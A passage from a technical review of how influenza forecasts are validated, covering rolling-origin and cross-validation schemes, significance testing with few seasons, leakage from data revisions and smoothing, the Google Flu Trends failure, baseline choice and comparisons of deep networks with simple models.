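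The modeller also has to decide how often to refit. Weekly refitting takes a lot of computation for some models. Ray and colleagues explain that each gradient boosting model in Flusion needs 100 fits for each of 23 quantiles, with every fit using a random 70% of the training seasons. That makes 2,300 fits per forecast origin, or 138,000 for a test with 60 origins. Lyu and colleagues retrain every eight time steps and use the fitted model for the next eight origins. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) trains on data up to mid-August and then forecasts 25 weeks of the following season. The best schedule for a test is the one the forecaster will follow in practice. A model that is refitted weekly in testing but yearly in use will probably do worse than its test scores suggest.

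### Other ways to split the record

Rolling-origin evaluation leaves much of a short record untested, because the first seasons are used only for training. Other schemes use more of the data but have other drawbacks. The table compares five of them on a record of seven seasons.

| Scheme | Smallest training set | Seasons tested | Trains on later data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random five-fold cross-validation | 80% of weeks | 7 | Yes, including the week after a test week |
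| Blocked five-fold cross-validation | 80% of weeks | 7 | Yes, but close to test weeks only at block edges |
| Leave-one-season-out | 6 seasons | 7 | Yes, from other winters |
| Single chronological split | 5 seasons | 2 | No |
| Rolling origin | 5 seasons, then growing | 2 | No |

Li proves that no ingenuity can get around this trade-off. For any scheme that trains only on data from before the test,

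smallest training set + data tested ≤ 1

where both are shares of the whole record. Here they are 5/7 and 2/7. Testing a third season would mean starting with four seasons of training data. Leave-one-season-out has shares of 6/7 and 1, and it can exceed the limit only because it trains on later seasons.

In random k-fold cross-validation, the modeller shuffles the weeks into k groups and holds out each group in turn, so most test weeks have close neighbours in the training data. Li shows that this can make a model look accurate even on pure noise, which is unpredictable. The model forecast the sum of the next 20 values by finding the most similar past case and copying its outcome. Neighbouring sums share 19 of their 20 values, so the model could do well by copying a neighbour. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes, although the true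 correlation was zero.

Blocked cross-validation cuts the record into continuous stretches, which keeps neighbouring weeks together. On the same noise, it gave a correlation of 0.004, even though the model trained on just as much later data. The harm came from training on data close to the test data, and a modeller can reduce it further by leaving a gap around each test block. But blocks of equal length can cut a winter in two, so the modeller trains on one half of an epidemic and tests on the other.

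Leave-one-season-out avoids this by making each block a whole season, with summer as the gap. Ray and colleagues excluded the off-season from the training data for their gradient boosting models, which leaves 21 weeks between seasons. Influenza forecasters like the scheme because it makes good use of the few seasons available. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* uses it because real-time test data arrive at one observation a week and performance varies a lot from season to season. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (2014) uses it to test each of 15 seasons with the other 14 as training data, close to the number available for a live forecast.

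A forecaster in 2016 did not have data from 2018, which is the objection to training a model on seasons later than the one being tested. Immunity left by one winter affects the next, and testing practices change over the years, so later seasons can contain information about an earlier one. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* covers the four seasons from 2015–16 to 2018–19. To compare its networks with Dante, an existing influenza model, on the same terms, the study trained them on every season except the one tested. It nevertheless calls training on later data inappropriate, and also gives results for a network trained only on earlier seasons. A longer gap between training and test data does not solve this problem because, as Li points out, a gap can deal with correlation that fades over time, but not with a process that changes.

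In a single chronological split, the modeller preserves the order of events by fitting the model once on the early part of the record and testing it on the rest. Lyu and colleagues describe this as common in studies of epidemics that spread between regions. If the record is short, the test may cover one winter or less, and a model that happens to suit that winter then looks better than it is.

### When ordinary cross-validation works

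Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that random cross-validation can be used for time series if the model is purely autoregressive and its errors are uncorrelated. If the model includes enough past values, only new noise remains each week, so training on neighbouring weeks reveals little about the noise in the held-out week. Bergmeir and colleagues argue that machine-learning models often meet this condition because they are flexible enough to contain a suitable autoregression as a special case. In their experiments, k-fold cross-validation compared well with testing on a later period.

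Lusompa (2025) disputes part of this in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, showing that cross-validation is still biased in general, even for vector autoregressions (which model several series together) and for models whose errors cannot be predicted from the past. The result concerns finite samples, so it is relevant to influenza records, which are short.

Caceres and Hyndman's R function *CVar* can check the condition. It cross-validates an autoregression and then applies the Ljung–Box test for correlation among the errors, by default over 24 lags. According to Quantargo's guide to the function, *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, if the test finds correlation, the cross-validated error may be too low and the modeller should not use it.

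Many influenza models would not qualify, because they use the week of the season or data from other places and so are not purely autoregressive. Errors also overlap at longer horizons. An unexpected surge one week in January adds error to every forecast for that week, whether it was made one week ahead or four. Conditions that last all winter can also make the errors correlated.

Empirical comparisons mostly favour keeping the data in order when the process changes. In the 2020 journal version of *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira and colleagues compared schemes for estimating a model's error, using 174 real series and three kinds of artificial ones. They applied each scheme to the first 70% of a series, refitted the model to all of that data, and checked how close the scheme's estimate came to the model's actual error on the last 30%. Blocked cross-validation worked well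 for stationary series. For non-stationary series, the most accurate estimates came from repeated holdout, in which the modeller picks origins at random, trains on a stretch of data before each and tests on the stretch after it. This is close to rolling-origin evaluation with a sliding window. The results therefore support keeping the data in order and using several test periods, but not specifically moving the origin one week at a time.

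Cerqueira and colleagues also explain that earlier studies favoured cross-validation because they used stationary series, most of them artificial, and gave the chronological method only one test period. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, compared eight schemes on data from a slowly changing process and reached a similar conclusion. Cross-validation often had the largest bias and variance, and schemes that kept the time order did better. Neither study was about influenza. Cerqueira and colleagues concentrated on half-hourly, hourly and daily series, and forecast only one step ahead.

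Forecasters want a test to identify the best model as well as estimate error accurately, and *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) evaluates schemes by how well they identify it. A scheme that overstated every model's error by the same amount would still rank the models correctly, but rolling-origin evaluation probably overstates some models' errors more than others'. It tests versions trained on less data than the final model, which will use the whole record, and Li argues that this handicaps complex models more. For example, a network that forecasts less accurately than a smooth seasonal curve after four seasons of training might forecast more accurately after ten.

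Li proposes reporting the scores at each training size instead of one average, to see whether the complex model is catching up. With influenza, these scores are hard to interpret because season 7 may be easier to forecast than season 6. Relative WIS helps, but only if the same seasons are also harder for the baseline to forecast.

### An example with seven seasons

Suppose a state has seven comparable seasons. The modeller fits several versions of a neural network to seasons 1 to 4, each with a different weight decay, and forecasts season 5 from every weekly origin. The modeller keeps the settings with the lowest average WIS, but their score in season 5 does not count as a test result. The modeller then refits the network to seasons 1 to 5 with those settings and forecasts season 6 week by week, adding each new week to the training data, then does the same for season 7.

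This is called nested tuning. The modeller makes every choice with data from before the test begins, so the test measures the whole procedure, including the tuning. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) likewise counts fitting, selection and scoring as parts of one validation process. Early stopping needs care because, after the refit, no held-out season remains for deciding when to stop training. One solution is to reuse the number of training passes that worked best for season 5.

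Settings chosen on one winter may suit only that winter. Leave-one-season-out within seasons 1 to 5 would give five tuning seasons. Some training data would come from after the season being predicted, but this could distort only the choice of settings, and seasons 6 and 7 would still provide a clean test. Li recommends this combination of cross-validation for tuning and strict time order for testing. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes a similar example, which uses leave-one-year-out cross-validation over ten years to select among 202 models and then tests in time order.

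Some forecasters tune much more often. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to write and select programs for forecasting COVID-19 admissions. For each forecasting period, the system chose a model using the preceding six weeks. This adapts quickly, but six weeks are only a small part of an epidemic wave. Lyu and colleagues instead tuned once on the first 100 observations, with the last 20 held out, and kept those settings for every later origin. In weekly influenza data, the 20 held-out observations could fall mostly in summer.

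With 30 weekly origins a season and four horizons, the two test seasons give

2 × 30 × 4 = 240 forecasts

for each place, or 60 per horizon. The 240 forecasts have only 66 different target weeks between them, because a week in mid-January is the target of four forecasts from four successive origins. Across FluSight's 53 places the total rises to 12,720 forecasts, which sounds like plenty. All of them come from the same two winters.

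Rolling-origin evaluation can still detect overfitting and help forecasters choose a model. If the network's relative weighted interval score (WIS) is 0.6 in the seasons it trained on and 1.2 in seasons 6 and 7, either it has overfitted or the process has changed. Either way, the baseline would have forecast those two seasons better. But the shortage of data remains, and it becomes obvious when two models have similar scores.

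### How sure is a difference between two models?

Suppose the network's average WIS is 4 admissions lower than an autoregression's over the two test seasons: 6 lower in season 6 and 2 lower in season 7. Comparing the models on the same weeks removes some of the noise, because a week that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The usual tool for such a comparison is the Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from 1995. It divides the average difference in score, d̄, by an estimate of its standard error:

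DM = d̄ / √V, where V = (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₖ₋₁)/n

Here n is the number of origins, γ₀ is the variance of the weekly differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j weeks apart. The sum stops at k − 1 because the errors of an ideal forecast k weeks ahead are correlated only when they are at most k − 1 weeks apart. FluSight's longest horizon is four weeks past the newest data, so the test includes three covariances.

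Suppose the weekly differences, averaged over the four horizons, have a standard deviation of 10. Differences one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows how the result depends on what the modeller counts as an independent observation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two models were equally good.

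| Method | Standard error | Difference / standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 independent weeks | 1.29 | 3.10 | 0.002 |
| Diebold–Mariano, three covariances | 2.38 | 1.68 | 0.09 |
| Two independent seasons | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |

Treating the weeks as independent makes the network look clearly better. The Diebold–Mariano test makes that conclusion much less certain, but it still assumes that results from December and March of the same winter are unrelated. If the network does well whenever an epidemic starts early, for instance, its advantage will last all season, and the test's three covariances won't capture that dependence.

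Counting seasons avoids that assumption. The standard error in the last row is no larger than in the row above, but it comes from only two numbers, 6 and 2, which give very little information about how much seasons vary. Calculating the p-value from a t distribution with one degree of freedom allows for this. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −21 to 29 admissions, so the network could be much better than the autoregression or much worse.

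If later seasons kept the same average and spread, the difference would pass the usual 5% threshold with five test seasons. Two seasons can be enough when the gap is large. If the network's WIS had been 42 lower in one season and 38 lower in the other, the p-value would be 0.03, assuming seasonal differences are roughly normally distributed. Two seasons can therefore reveal that a model fails badly, but they can rarely show which of two reasonable models is better.

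Resampling is a common alternative to formulas. In a bootstrap, the modeller repeatedly draws from the test data with replacement and recalculates the average difference each time. The draws have to keep correlated weeks together. Lyu and colleagues resample whole months, which preserves the correlation within a month but treats January and February of the same epidemic as independent. Resampling whole seasons would solve this if there were enough of them. With only two seasons, the only possible averages are 2, 4 and 6, all of which favour the network. The bootstrap therefore makes the network's advantage look certain, even though there are no data from a third season.

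Better scoring can make model comparisons somewhat more reliable without more data. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2025) finds that when observations are correlated over time, scoring several jointly gives less variable results than scoring each separately, and selects the right model more often. The WIS scores each week separately, so FluSight comparisons that use it lack this advantage.

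A simple calculation shows how many seasons a convincing result needs. If two models are equally good, each season is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all S test seasons favour the same model is then

2 × (1/2)^S

If two models are equally likely to win each season, and seasons are independent, the probability that the same model wins every season is 0.5 for two seasons, 0.125 for four and 0.031 for six. Without assumptions about how the differences between the models' scores are distributed, a forecaster therefore needs at least six test seasons, all with the same winner, to reach the 5% significance level. The hospital admissions data have only four typical seasons, and some of those have to be used to train the models.

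## Why can a good held-out score still mislead?

A model can beat the baseline on seasons outside its training data and still do badly in live use. With only two or three test seasons, the good score may be luck. The test may also be flawed because the modeller used data that weren't yet available on the forecast date, reported whichever of many candidate models scored best on the test seasons, or chose a baseline that was too easy to beat.

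### Data vintages and revisions

A data vintage is a surveillance series as it stood on a given date. Hospitals send late reports and corrections, so the same week can have different values in different vintages. Suppose a state reports 80 admissions for the week just ended, raises the figure to 100 a few days later, and then records 110 for the following week. A last-value forecast made from the first report is 80, which is 30 too low. A modeller who applies the same rule years later to the final data forecasts 100 and misses by only 10. The error is smaller only because the final data include 20 admissions that had not been reported when the original forecast was made.

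This is a form of leakage, which means training or testing a model on information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, warns that testing on later data can exaggerate a model's performance. Modellers can avoid this by forecasting from the data vintage that existed at each origin and scoring the forecasts against the final figures. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of the field, calls this simulated real-time forecasting.

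Even with the right vintage, the newest figures are less complete than the older ones. In a vintage from early January, the November values are almost final, but the value for the latest week is a first report. A model trained on that vintage learns mostly from corrected values and then has to forecast from an uncorrected one. If first reports are usually 10% too low, its forecasts will tend to be too low as well. *Forecasting* describes also training the model on values as they first appeared, which lets it learn the usual correction. This requires an archive of past vintages, which is often incomplete. When Kandula and Shaman studied revisions to ILI data in 2019, they had first-release figures for the country and its ten health regions, but none for individual states.

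A held-out score can also mislead when the model is pretrained, because the huge collection of time series it was trained on may already include the seasons used to test it. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit audit of the information available to each model. It adds that this concern is not evidence that any particular version of Chronos, one such pretrained model, was trained on its test data.

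### How revisions produced an 11% improvement

The clearest measurement of revision leakage comes from COVID-19 forecasting. Aygün and colleagues built an AI system that writes and selects forecasting programs, and tested it on hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. Its model had an average WIS of 25.9, 11% better than the 29.1 scored by the ensemble from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, CDC's counterpart to FluSight. But the Hub's teams had submitted their forecasts during the season, while the AI system used data as they stood on 1 May 2025.

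Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-analysed the results using files that Aygün and colleagues shared. They grouped 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much subsequent reports changed the last value available to the teams. For each group, they divided the AI model's average weighted interval score (WIS) by the ensemble's.

| Later change in the last data point | Share of state-weeks | WIS relative to the ensemble |
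|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two were equally accurate where the last value barely changed, but the AI model's score was 31% better where that value changed by more than a quarter. Sorting by the number of admissions instead of the percentage gave a similar pattern, with the relative score falling from 1.01 for changes of at most one admission to 0.81 for changes of more than 25.

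A few cases had a large effect on the average. In the nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, the AI model's average WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189, which accounts for 20% of the overall difference between the two. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of it, and Bracher and Funk note that holiday data are especially prone to revision.

Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they ignored later revisions to the data, but they attributed the improvement to better forecasting. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of it. The table strongly supports their conclusion, because a better method should also have had an advantage where the data hardly changed. It does not rule out a small real gain, since the model still scored 8% better where revisions were only 1–5%. Running the same programs on the data available at the time would show how much of the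 gain remains. Matching the ensemble is still a good result, and a revised version of the system later did well in real time.

The same thing can happen with influenza, because hospitals report both influenza and COVID-19 admissions through the NHSN, and the forecasting challenges for the two diseases use the same quantiles and horizons. Influenza admissions also often peak around Christmas, when late reports are common. The average effect may be smaller, since most revisions to influenza admissions are minor. *Back2Future* (2021), which models revisions to epidemic data, describes influenza forecasting as much less noisy than COVID-19 forecasting.

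The size of revisions to ILI data varies by place. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that the root-mean-square difference between first-release and final ILI percentages was about 0.18 percentage points nationally, but 0.83 in the region that includes California. A test on final data could therefore be badly misleading in that region but might be nearly fair nationally. When Yang, Santillana and Kou reran their national ILI model on unrevised data, for example, its accuracy hardly changed.

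Giving every model the final data makes a comparison fairer but can still change the ranking. Models that rely heavily on the last data point benefit most, because later revisions usually change that point most. Bracher and Funk argue that the best way to benchmark a new model is to submit its forecasts before the outcomes are known.

### Leakage from scaling and smoothing

Leakage can also occur when a modeller processes the whole series before splitting it into training and test data. Smoothing is the most dangerous step. A centred three-week average replaces each week's value with the mean of that week, the week before and the week after. Suppose admissions were 100 last week and 120 this week, and the smoothed value for this week is 130. Then next week's admissions must be

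3 × 130 − 120 − 100 = 170

A model given the centred average alongside the raw values can learn to calculate next week's figure from them, and so forecast perfectly one week ahead. It would fail in live use, because nobody can calculate this week's centred average until next week's figure arrives.

Smoothing both the inputs and the targets can also make a held-out score misleading. Suppose weekly changes in admissions are pure noise. Each change in the three-week average is the mean of three weekly changes, two of which also contributed to the previous change in the average. Successive changes in the smoothed series therefore have a correlation of 2/3, and a simple regression on the previous change can explain 44% of their variance. The model's apparent ability to predict whether influenza will rise or fall comes only from the overlap that the smoothing created.

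Decomposition, which splits a series into parts such as trend, season and remainder, often has the same flaw, because many methods use earlier and later weeks to estimate the trend. The modeller can avoid this by repeating the decomposition at each forecast origin with only the data available then. Smoothing is safe if it averages only the current and previous weeks.

Scaling usually leaks less, but it can still reveal the size of the coming epidemic. Suppose a state's earlier seasons peaked at 800 admissions and the test season peaks at 1,200. If the modeller divides the whole series by its maximum, the highest training value becomes 0.67, and a network whose output cannot exceed 1 can forecast up to 1,200 admissions, the peak of the test season. If the modeller scaled by the training maximum instead, the same network could not forecast more than 800.

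The influenza model ARGO is a mild example. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) used search volumes from Google Correlate, which standardized each search term over its whole record, from 2004 to March 2015. The scaled value for a week in 2010 therefore depended partly on later searches. This probably did little harm, because a regression can largely undo a change of scale by adjusting its coefficients.

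### Choosing the luckiest model

Suppose a modeller tests 100 equally good versions of a network on one season and reports the best score. Each score includes some luck. If the luck is independent and normally distributed, the best version will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If every version has a true relative WIS of 1.00, meaning it only matches the baseline, and the standard deviation is 0.05, the reported score would be about 0.87. The network would then appear to beat the baseline by 13%.

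In practice, the scores are correlated because the versions forecast the same weeks, and a sudden surge worsens most of their scores at once. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, a share ρ of the variance is common to all versions and does not affect which one wins. The winner's expected advantage comes only from the remaining share, 1 − ρ, so it is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives this advantage in standard deviations.

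| Versions tested | Independent scores | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 versions would appear to have a relative WIS of about 0.96 instead of 0.87. But if the season happened to suit this kind of network, that shared luck still makes all 100 scores too good.

Choosing the version with the best score is still sensible when some versions really are better. Suppose true skill and luck are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-scoring of 100 versions will then score about 0.18 better than average, and about half of that advantage will be real. So the modeller has probably chosen a good version, but its score exaggerates how good it is. Nested tuning removes this bias, as long as the modeller doesn't change the model after seeing the test result.

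The COVID-19 study illustrates both situations. For its main result, the AI system chose each program using only weeks before the test, so selection did not inflate that score. Aygün and colleagues also tried dozens of other forecasting strategies, including hybrids of existing models, and reported that 14 beat the ensemble. This comparison covered 52 places and four horizons but only three forecast dates. All 14 were tested on the same few weeks, so their results are not 14 independent confirmations. They also had the advantage of revised data.

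Selection can happen even if no one tests 100 models. If many research groups try different networks on the same public seasons and only the successful ones publish, readers see only the best of many results. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) examines a similar problem, in which a new method looks better because researchers chose only a few datasets or competing models for the comparison.

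### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known influenza model to have passed a held-out test and then failed. Launched in 2008, it used internet searches to estimate the current week's ILI percentage a week or two before CDC published its figure. Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common search terms in the United States. They compared each term with 128 weeks of ILI data from nine regions (1,152 data points) and ranked the terms by their average correlation with ILI. The final model used the top 45.

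The correlation between data points was a bigger problem than the large number of terms. If the 1,152 points had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16 by chance. With 20 independent observations, it would have reached about 0.9. The data covered four winters in regions that share most of their epidemics, so they were much closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,152.

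Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) explain in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that Google's engineers tested for overfitting by holding out one season. The correlations were similar to those in the training data, which suggested that the model was not overfitted. But the held-out season, 2007–08, was another winter epidemic, so a search term that merely followed the calendar would also have passed the test.

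The H1N1 pandemic began in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. Influenza-like illness (ILI) reached 2.7% of visits nationally that spring, but the Google Flu Trends estimate peaked at 1.5%, according to Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. They found that the model's estimates explained 91% of the variation in national ILI during the fitting period and 64% afterwards. For the Mid-Atlantic states, the figure fell from 79% to 27%.

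Google replaced the model that September with one that used about 160 search terms and included the first months of the pandemic in its training data. The new model tracked the autumn wave well, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated ILI at 10.6% of visits, while CDC's figure was 6.1%.

This last failure did not show up in the correlation. Olson and colleagues found that the updated model still explained 90% of the weekly variation in 2012–13, because its estimates rose and fell at about the right times. Even estimates that were always twice the true value would correlate perfectly with it. A hospital planner would have needed a measure of error in percentage points.

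### Overfitting or changed searches?

In 2014, critics argued that the first model had partly learned to detect winter, and that the small number of data points made overfitting likely. They thought changes to Google's search engine were a more important cause of the later errors. Google began suggesting additional searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have increased searches about influenza without any increase in illness. News coverage may have contributed too, but the critics doubted that a single media panic could explain two years of overestimates.

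The 2009 failure seems to have had both causes. Cook and colleagues found that searches about complications of influenza, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from the ILI figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked ILI closely. This change in behaviour caused such a large error because the selection method had favoured indirect terms. Only 2% of the model's search volume came from terms containing the word "flu".

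Yang and colleagues provide more evidence of overfitting. When they used Google Correlate to find the search terms that best matched ILI up to March 2009, the list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When they added data from the pandemic, most of the terms were about influenza, because the pandemic caused illness outside winter and terms that only followed the season no longer matched as well.

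Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the overestimates after 2011, because the training data for Google's updated model included that off-season epidemic. One week's error also helped to predict the next week's, so Google could have corrected much of the bias by comparing its estimates with each new CDC report. Outsiders cannot fully settle whether overfitting contributed, because Google never published the full list of search terms.

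### Was a more adaptable model the answer?

Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, and closed the service in 2015. ARGO, a different approach that Yang and colleagues published that year, combined 52 past weeks of ILI with 100 search terms and re-estimated all the coefficients every week from the latest two years of data. Each fit had 152 coefficients, plus a constant, and only 104 weeks of data, which made ordinary least squares impossible. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values set most of them to zero, so on average only 14 search terms remained.

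From March 2009 to July 2015, ARGO's average absolute error was 35% lower than that of a rule that repeated the previous week's ILI value. Google Flu Trends' error was 83% higher than the rule's. ARGO also underestimated the start of the 2009 pandemic, but it corrected itself the following week by giving more weight to searches.

Yang and colleagues chose ARGO's search terms using only data that preceded each test period. But they designed the model after the failures of Google Flu Trends were public and most of the test seasons were over, so its design benefited from knowledge that no forecaster had in 2009.

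In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) found that the last-value rule missed the ILI percentage by an average of 0.20 percentage points from March 2007 to August 2015, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Google's average error was still 0.38 after its first update.

Using final CDC figures helped the rule somewhat, because in real time it would have had to start from first reports. With first reports, its average error was 0.27 points, still lower than Google's 0.42. Part of the increase in error came from a change in the weeks tested, since first reports were missing for many summer weeks, when errors are usually small. A two-parameter regression that Katsikopoulos and colleagues re-estimated every week did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

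Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that simple rules can outperform complex models in changing conditions because they avoid overfitting and adapt quickly. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity itself improves accuracy and asks whether adaptability matters more. ARGO's results favour Castle's view. ARGO had far more coefficients than the last-value rule and beat it in every season tested, but it kept adjusting to new data and was strongly penalised for complexity.

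Kandula and Shaman think the failure of Google Flu Trends has been exaggerated. Outside the 2012–13 season, its mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first reports, a smaller gap than its famous overestimates suggest, and its estimates were available earlier. They then corrected Google's estimates using recent values from both Google and the CDC, which reduced the mean squared error in 2012–13 from 5.75 to 0.62. Across five seasons, forecasts one to four weeks ahead had a mean squared error of 0.61 with the corrected search data and 0.76 without it. Searches therefore contained useful information about influenza, although Google's model on its own was a poor way to use it.

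### Weak baselines and easy seasons

The choice of baseline can make a bad result look good. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried predicting each week's ILI from the same week a year earlier, which missed by an average of 0.73 percentage points. Google Flu Trends would have looked impressive against that baseline, with about half the error, but it had nearly twice the error of using last week's value as the forecast.

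The choice of baseline also affects how large a real improvement appears. Yang and colleagues found that ARGO's average error was 65% lower than that of Google Flu Trends, 35% lower than that of the last-value rule and 30% lower than that of an autoregression on the previous three weeks. All three figures are correct, but the last is the most informative for someone deciding whether search data are worth the trouble. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on data from the COVID-19 and influenza forecasting challenges and found that the choice greatly affected how good other models appeared.

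The FluSight baseline's prediction intervals are too narrow, so a model can score better than the baseline without forecasting the course of the epidemic any better. If forecast errors are roughly normal, widening the baseline's 2022–23 intervals to the correct size while keeping the same medians would lower its expected WIS by about 4% one week ahead and 7% four weeks ahead. A relative WIS of 0.95 may therefore reflect only better-calibrated intervals. These are useful to planners, but they are not evidence that the model can predict when admissions will rise. Comparing the errors of the medians as well would help distinguish better intervals from better point forecasts.

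A single test season can mislead even more than a weak baseline. The table shows Yang and colleagues' average absolute errors for national ILI, each divided by the error of the last-value rule in the same season.

| Season | Google Flu Trends | Three-week autoregression | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 | 3.28 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 | 5.03 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
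| 2014–15 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Anyone who tested Google Flu Trends only in 2013–14 would have concluded that it was better than both the last-value rule and the autoregression. A test only in 2012–13 would have shown an error five times that of the last-value rule. Google's updates in 2013 and 2014 could explain some of the improvement, but Kandula and Shaman found that the final version was not much better than earlier ones outside 2012–13. ARGO beat the last-value rule in every season, but its advantage ranged from 25% to 61%.

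A flexible model can easily forecast a season that resembles its training data, including their chance features. A network that had wrongly learned to expect a peak in the last week of December would have scored well in both 2023–24 and 2025–26. In 2022–23, when admissions peaked in early December, it would have forecast further growth just as the epidemic began to decline.

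## Do deep models beat simple ones on past influenza data?

Published comparisons on past influenza data disagree. Some researchers report that deep networks beat every simple model they tried, while others find that a network forecasts less accurately than an autoregression, or even than repeating last week's value. These results come from tests that cover very different periods. One test spans about seven winters, another spans six months, and a third probably includes no winter.

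### Early networks and the 966-week benchmark

Researchers began using deep learning to forecast influenza in the late 2010s. EpiDeep, published by Adhikari and colleagues in 2019, used a neural network to find past seasons that resembled the current one so far, and based its ILI forecast on them. Other groups tried convolutional networks, which pick out short patterns in a series, and attention, which weights the inputs by their relevance. In 2020, Cola-GNN used attention to estimate how much one region's epidemic helps to predict another's. Lyu and colleagues list four epidemic networks of this kind, published between 2020 and 2025, none of which had a rolling-origin test.

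Many machine-learning researchers know influenza only from one dataset, which they use alongside electricity, traffic and weather data to rank new transformers. It contains 966 weeks of national CDC data, from January 2002 to June 2020. The usual split assigns the first 70% to training, the next 10% to tuning and the last 20% to testing. The test set therefore covers 193 weeks, starting in October 2016, and includes four winters, the last of which was disrupted by COVID-19.

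In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) used this file to compare several transformers with very simple linear models. One of the linear models, DLinear, splits the recent past into a smooth trend and a remainder, forecasts each as a weighted sum of past values, and adds the two. At 24 weeks ahead, its mean squared error was 2.2, against 3.2 for FEDformer, the best of the transformers. The linear models also did better at 36, 48 and 60 weeks. FEDformer's error at 24 weeks was still higher than DLinear's even after the much longer training that Assandri and colleagues tried, so undertraining does not fully explain the gap.

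The result is good evidence against those transformers, but weak evidence about forecasts for the next few weeks. The forecasts were for 24 weeks or more ahead, so a forecaster in January would be predicting summer. At that range, repeating the last value works badly (its error was 6.6), and skill depends mostly on knowing the seasonal cycle. The scores also average over seven columns of data, including the number of clinics that reported, which is not a measure of influenza.

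### Eight places in China

Zhang and colleagues ran a test much closer to what a health agency does. They started with six years of weekly ILI data from seven mainland provinces and cities and from Hong Kong, and forecast one to four weeks ahead. They then added a week of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this through two more years of data, up to March 2019.

Their network fed data from past periods of 4 to 28 weeks into separate GRU modules and combined the results. One comparison model was ARMA–GARCH, an autoregressive model that also estimates how the size of its errors changes over time. The other was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves for week of the year and humidity, with terms for holidays and population density. The GAM did not use recent ILI values.

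ARMA–GARCH had the lowest error in all eight places for forecasts one week ahead. Its average percentage error ranged from 8% to 18%, compared with 12.5% to 22% for the network. The results are more mixed at longer horizons, as the average percentage errors for two of the cities show.

| City | Weeks ahead | GAM | GRU network | ARMA–GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 1 | 20.2 | 17.2 | 13.9 |
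| Beijing | 2 | 20.6 | 18.1 | 18.4 |
| Beijing | 3 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 23.4 |
| Beijing | 4 | 21.2 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| Chongqing | 1 | 41.1 | 21.8 | 12.0 |
| Chongqing | 2 | 42.3 | 26.0 | 17.7 |
| Chongqing | 3 | 43.4 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| Chongqing | 4 | 44.2 | 33.2 | 26.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ARMA–GARCH was best at every horizon, but in Beijing the network matched it at two weeks and clearly beat it at three and four. The GAM also beat ARMA–GARCH there from three weeks on. Beijing's epidemics peak at much the same time every winter, so the time of year predicts them well, and at four weeks the network was less than one percentage point better than a model that used little else. In Chongqing, where the time of year is a poor predictor, ARMA–GARCH was best at every horizon.

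The network's predicted peaks came one to three weeks late in almost every season in most places. A rule that repeats last week's value is one week late when it forecasts one week ahead, so the network warned of peaks no earlier than that rule would have, and often later. The rule was not among the three models, so these results don't show whether the network would have beaten it on average error.

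### Two studies that favour deep networks

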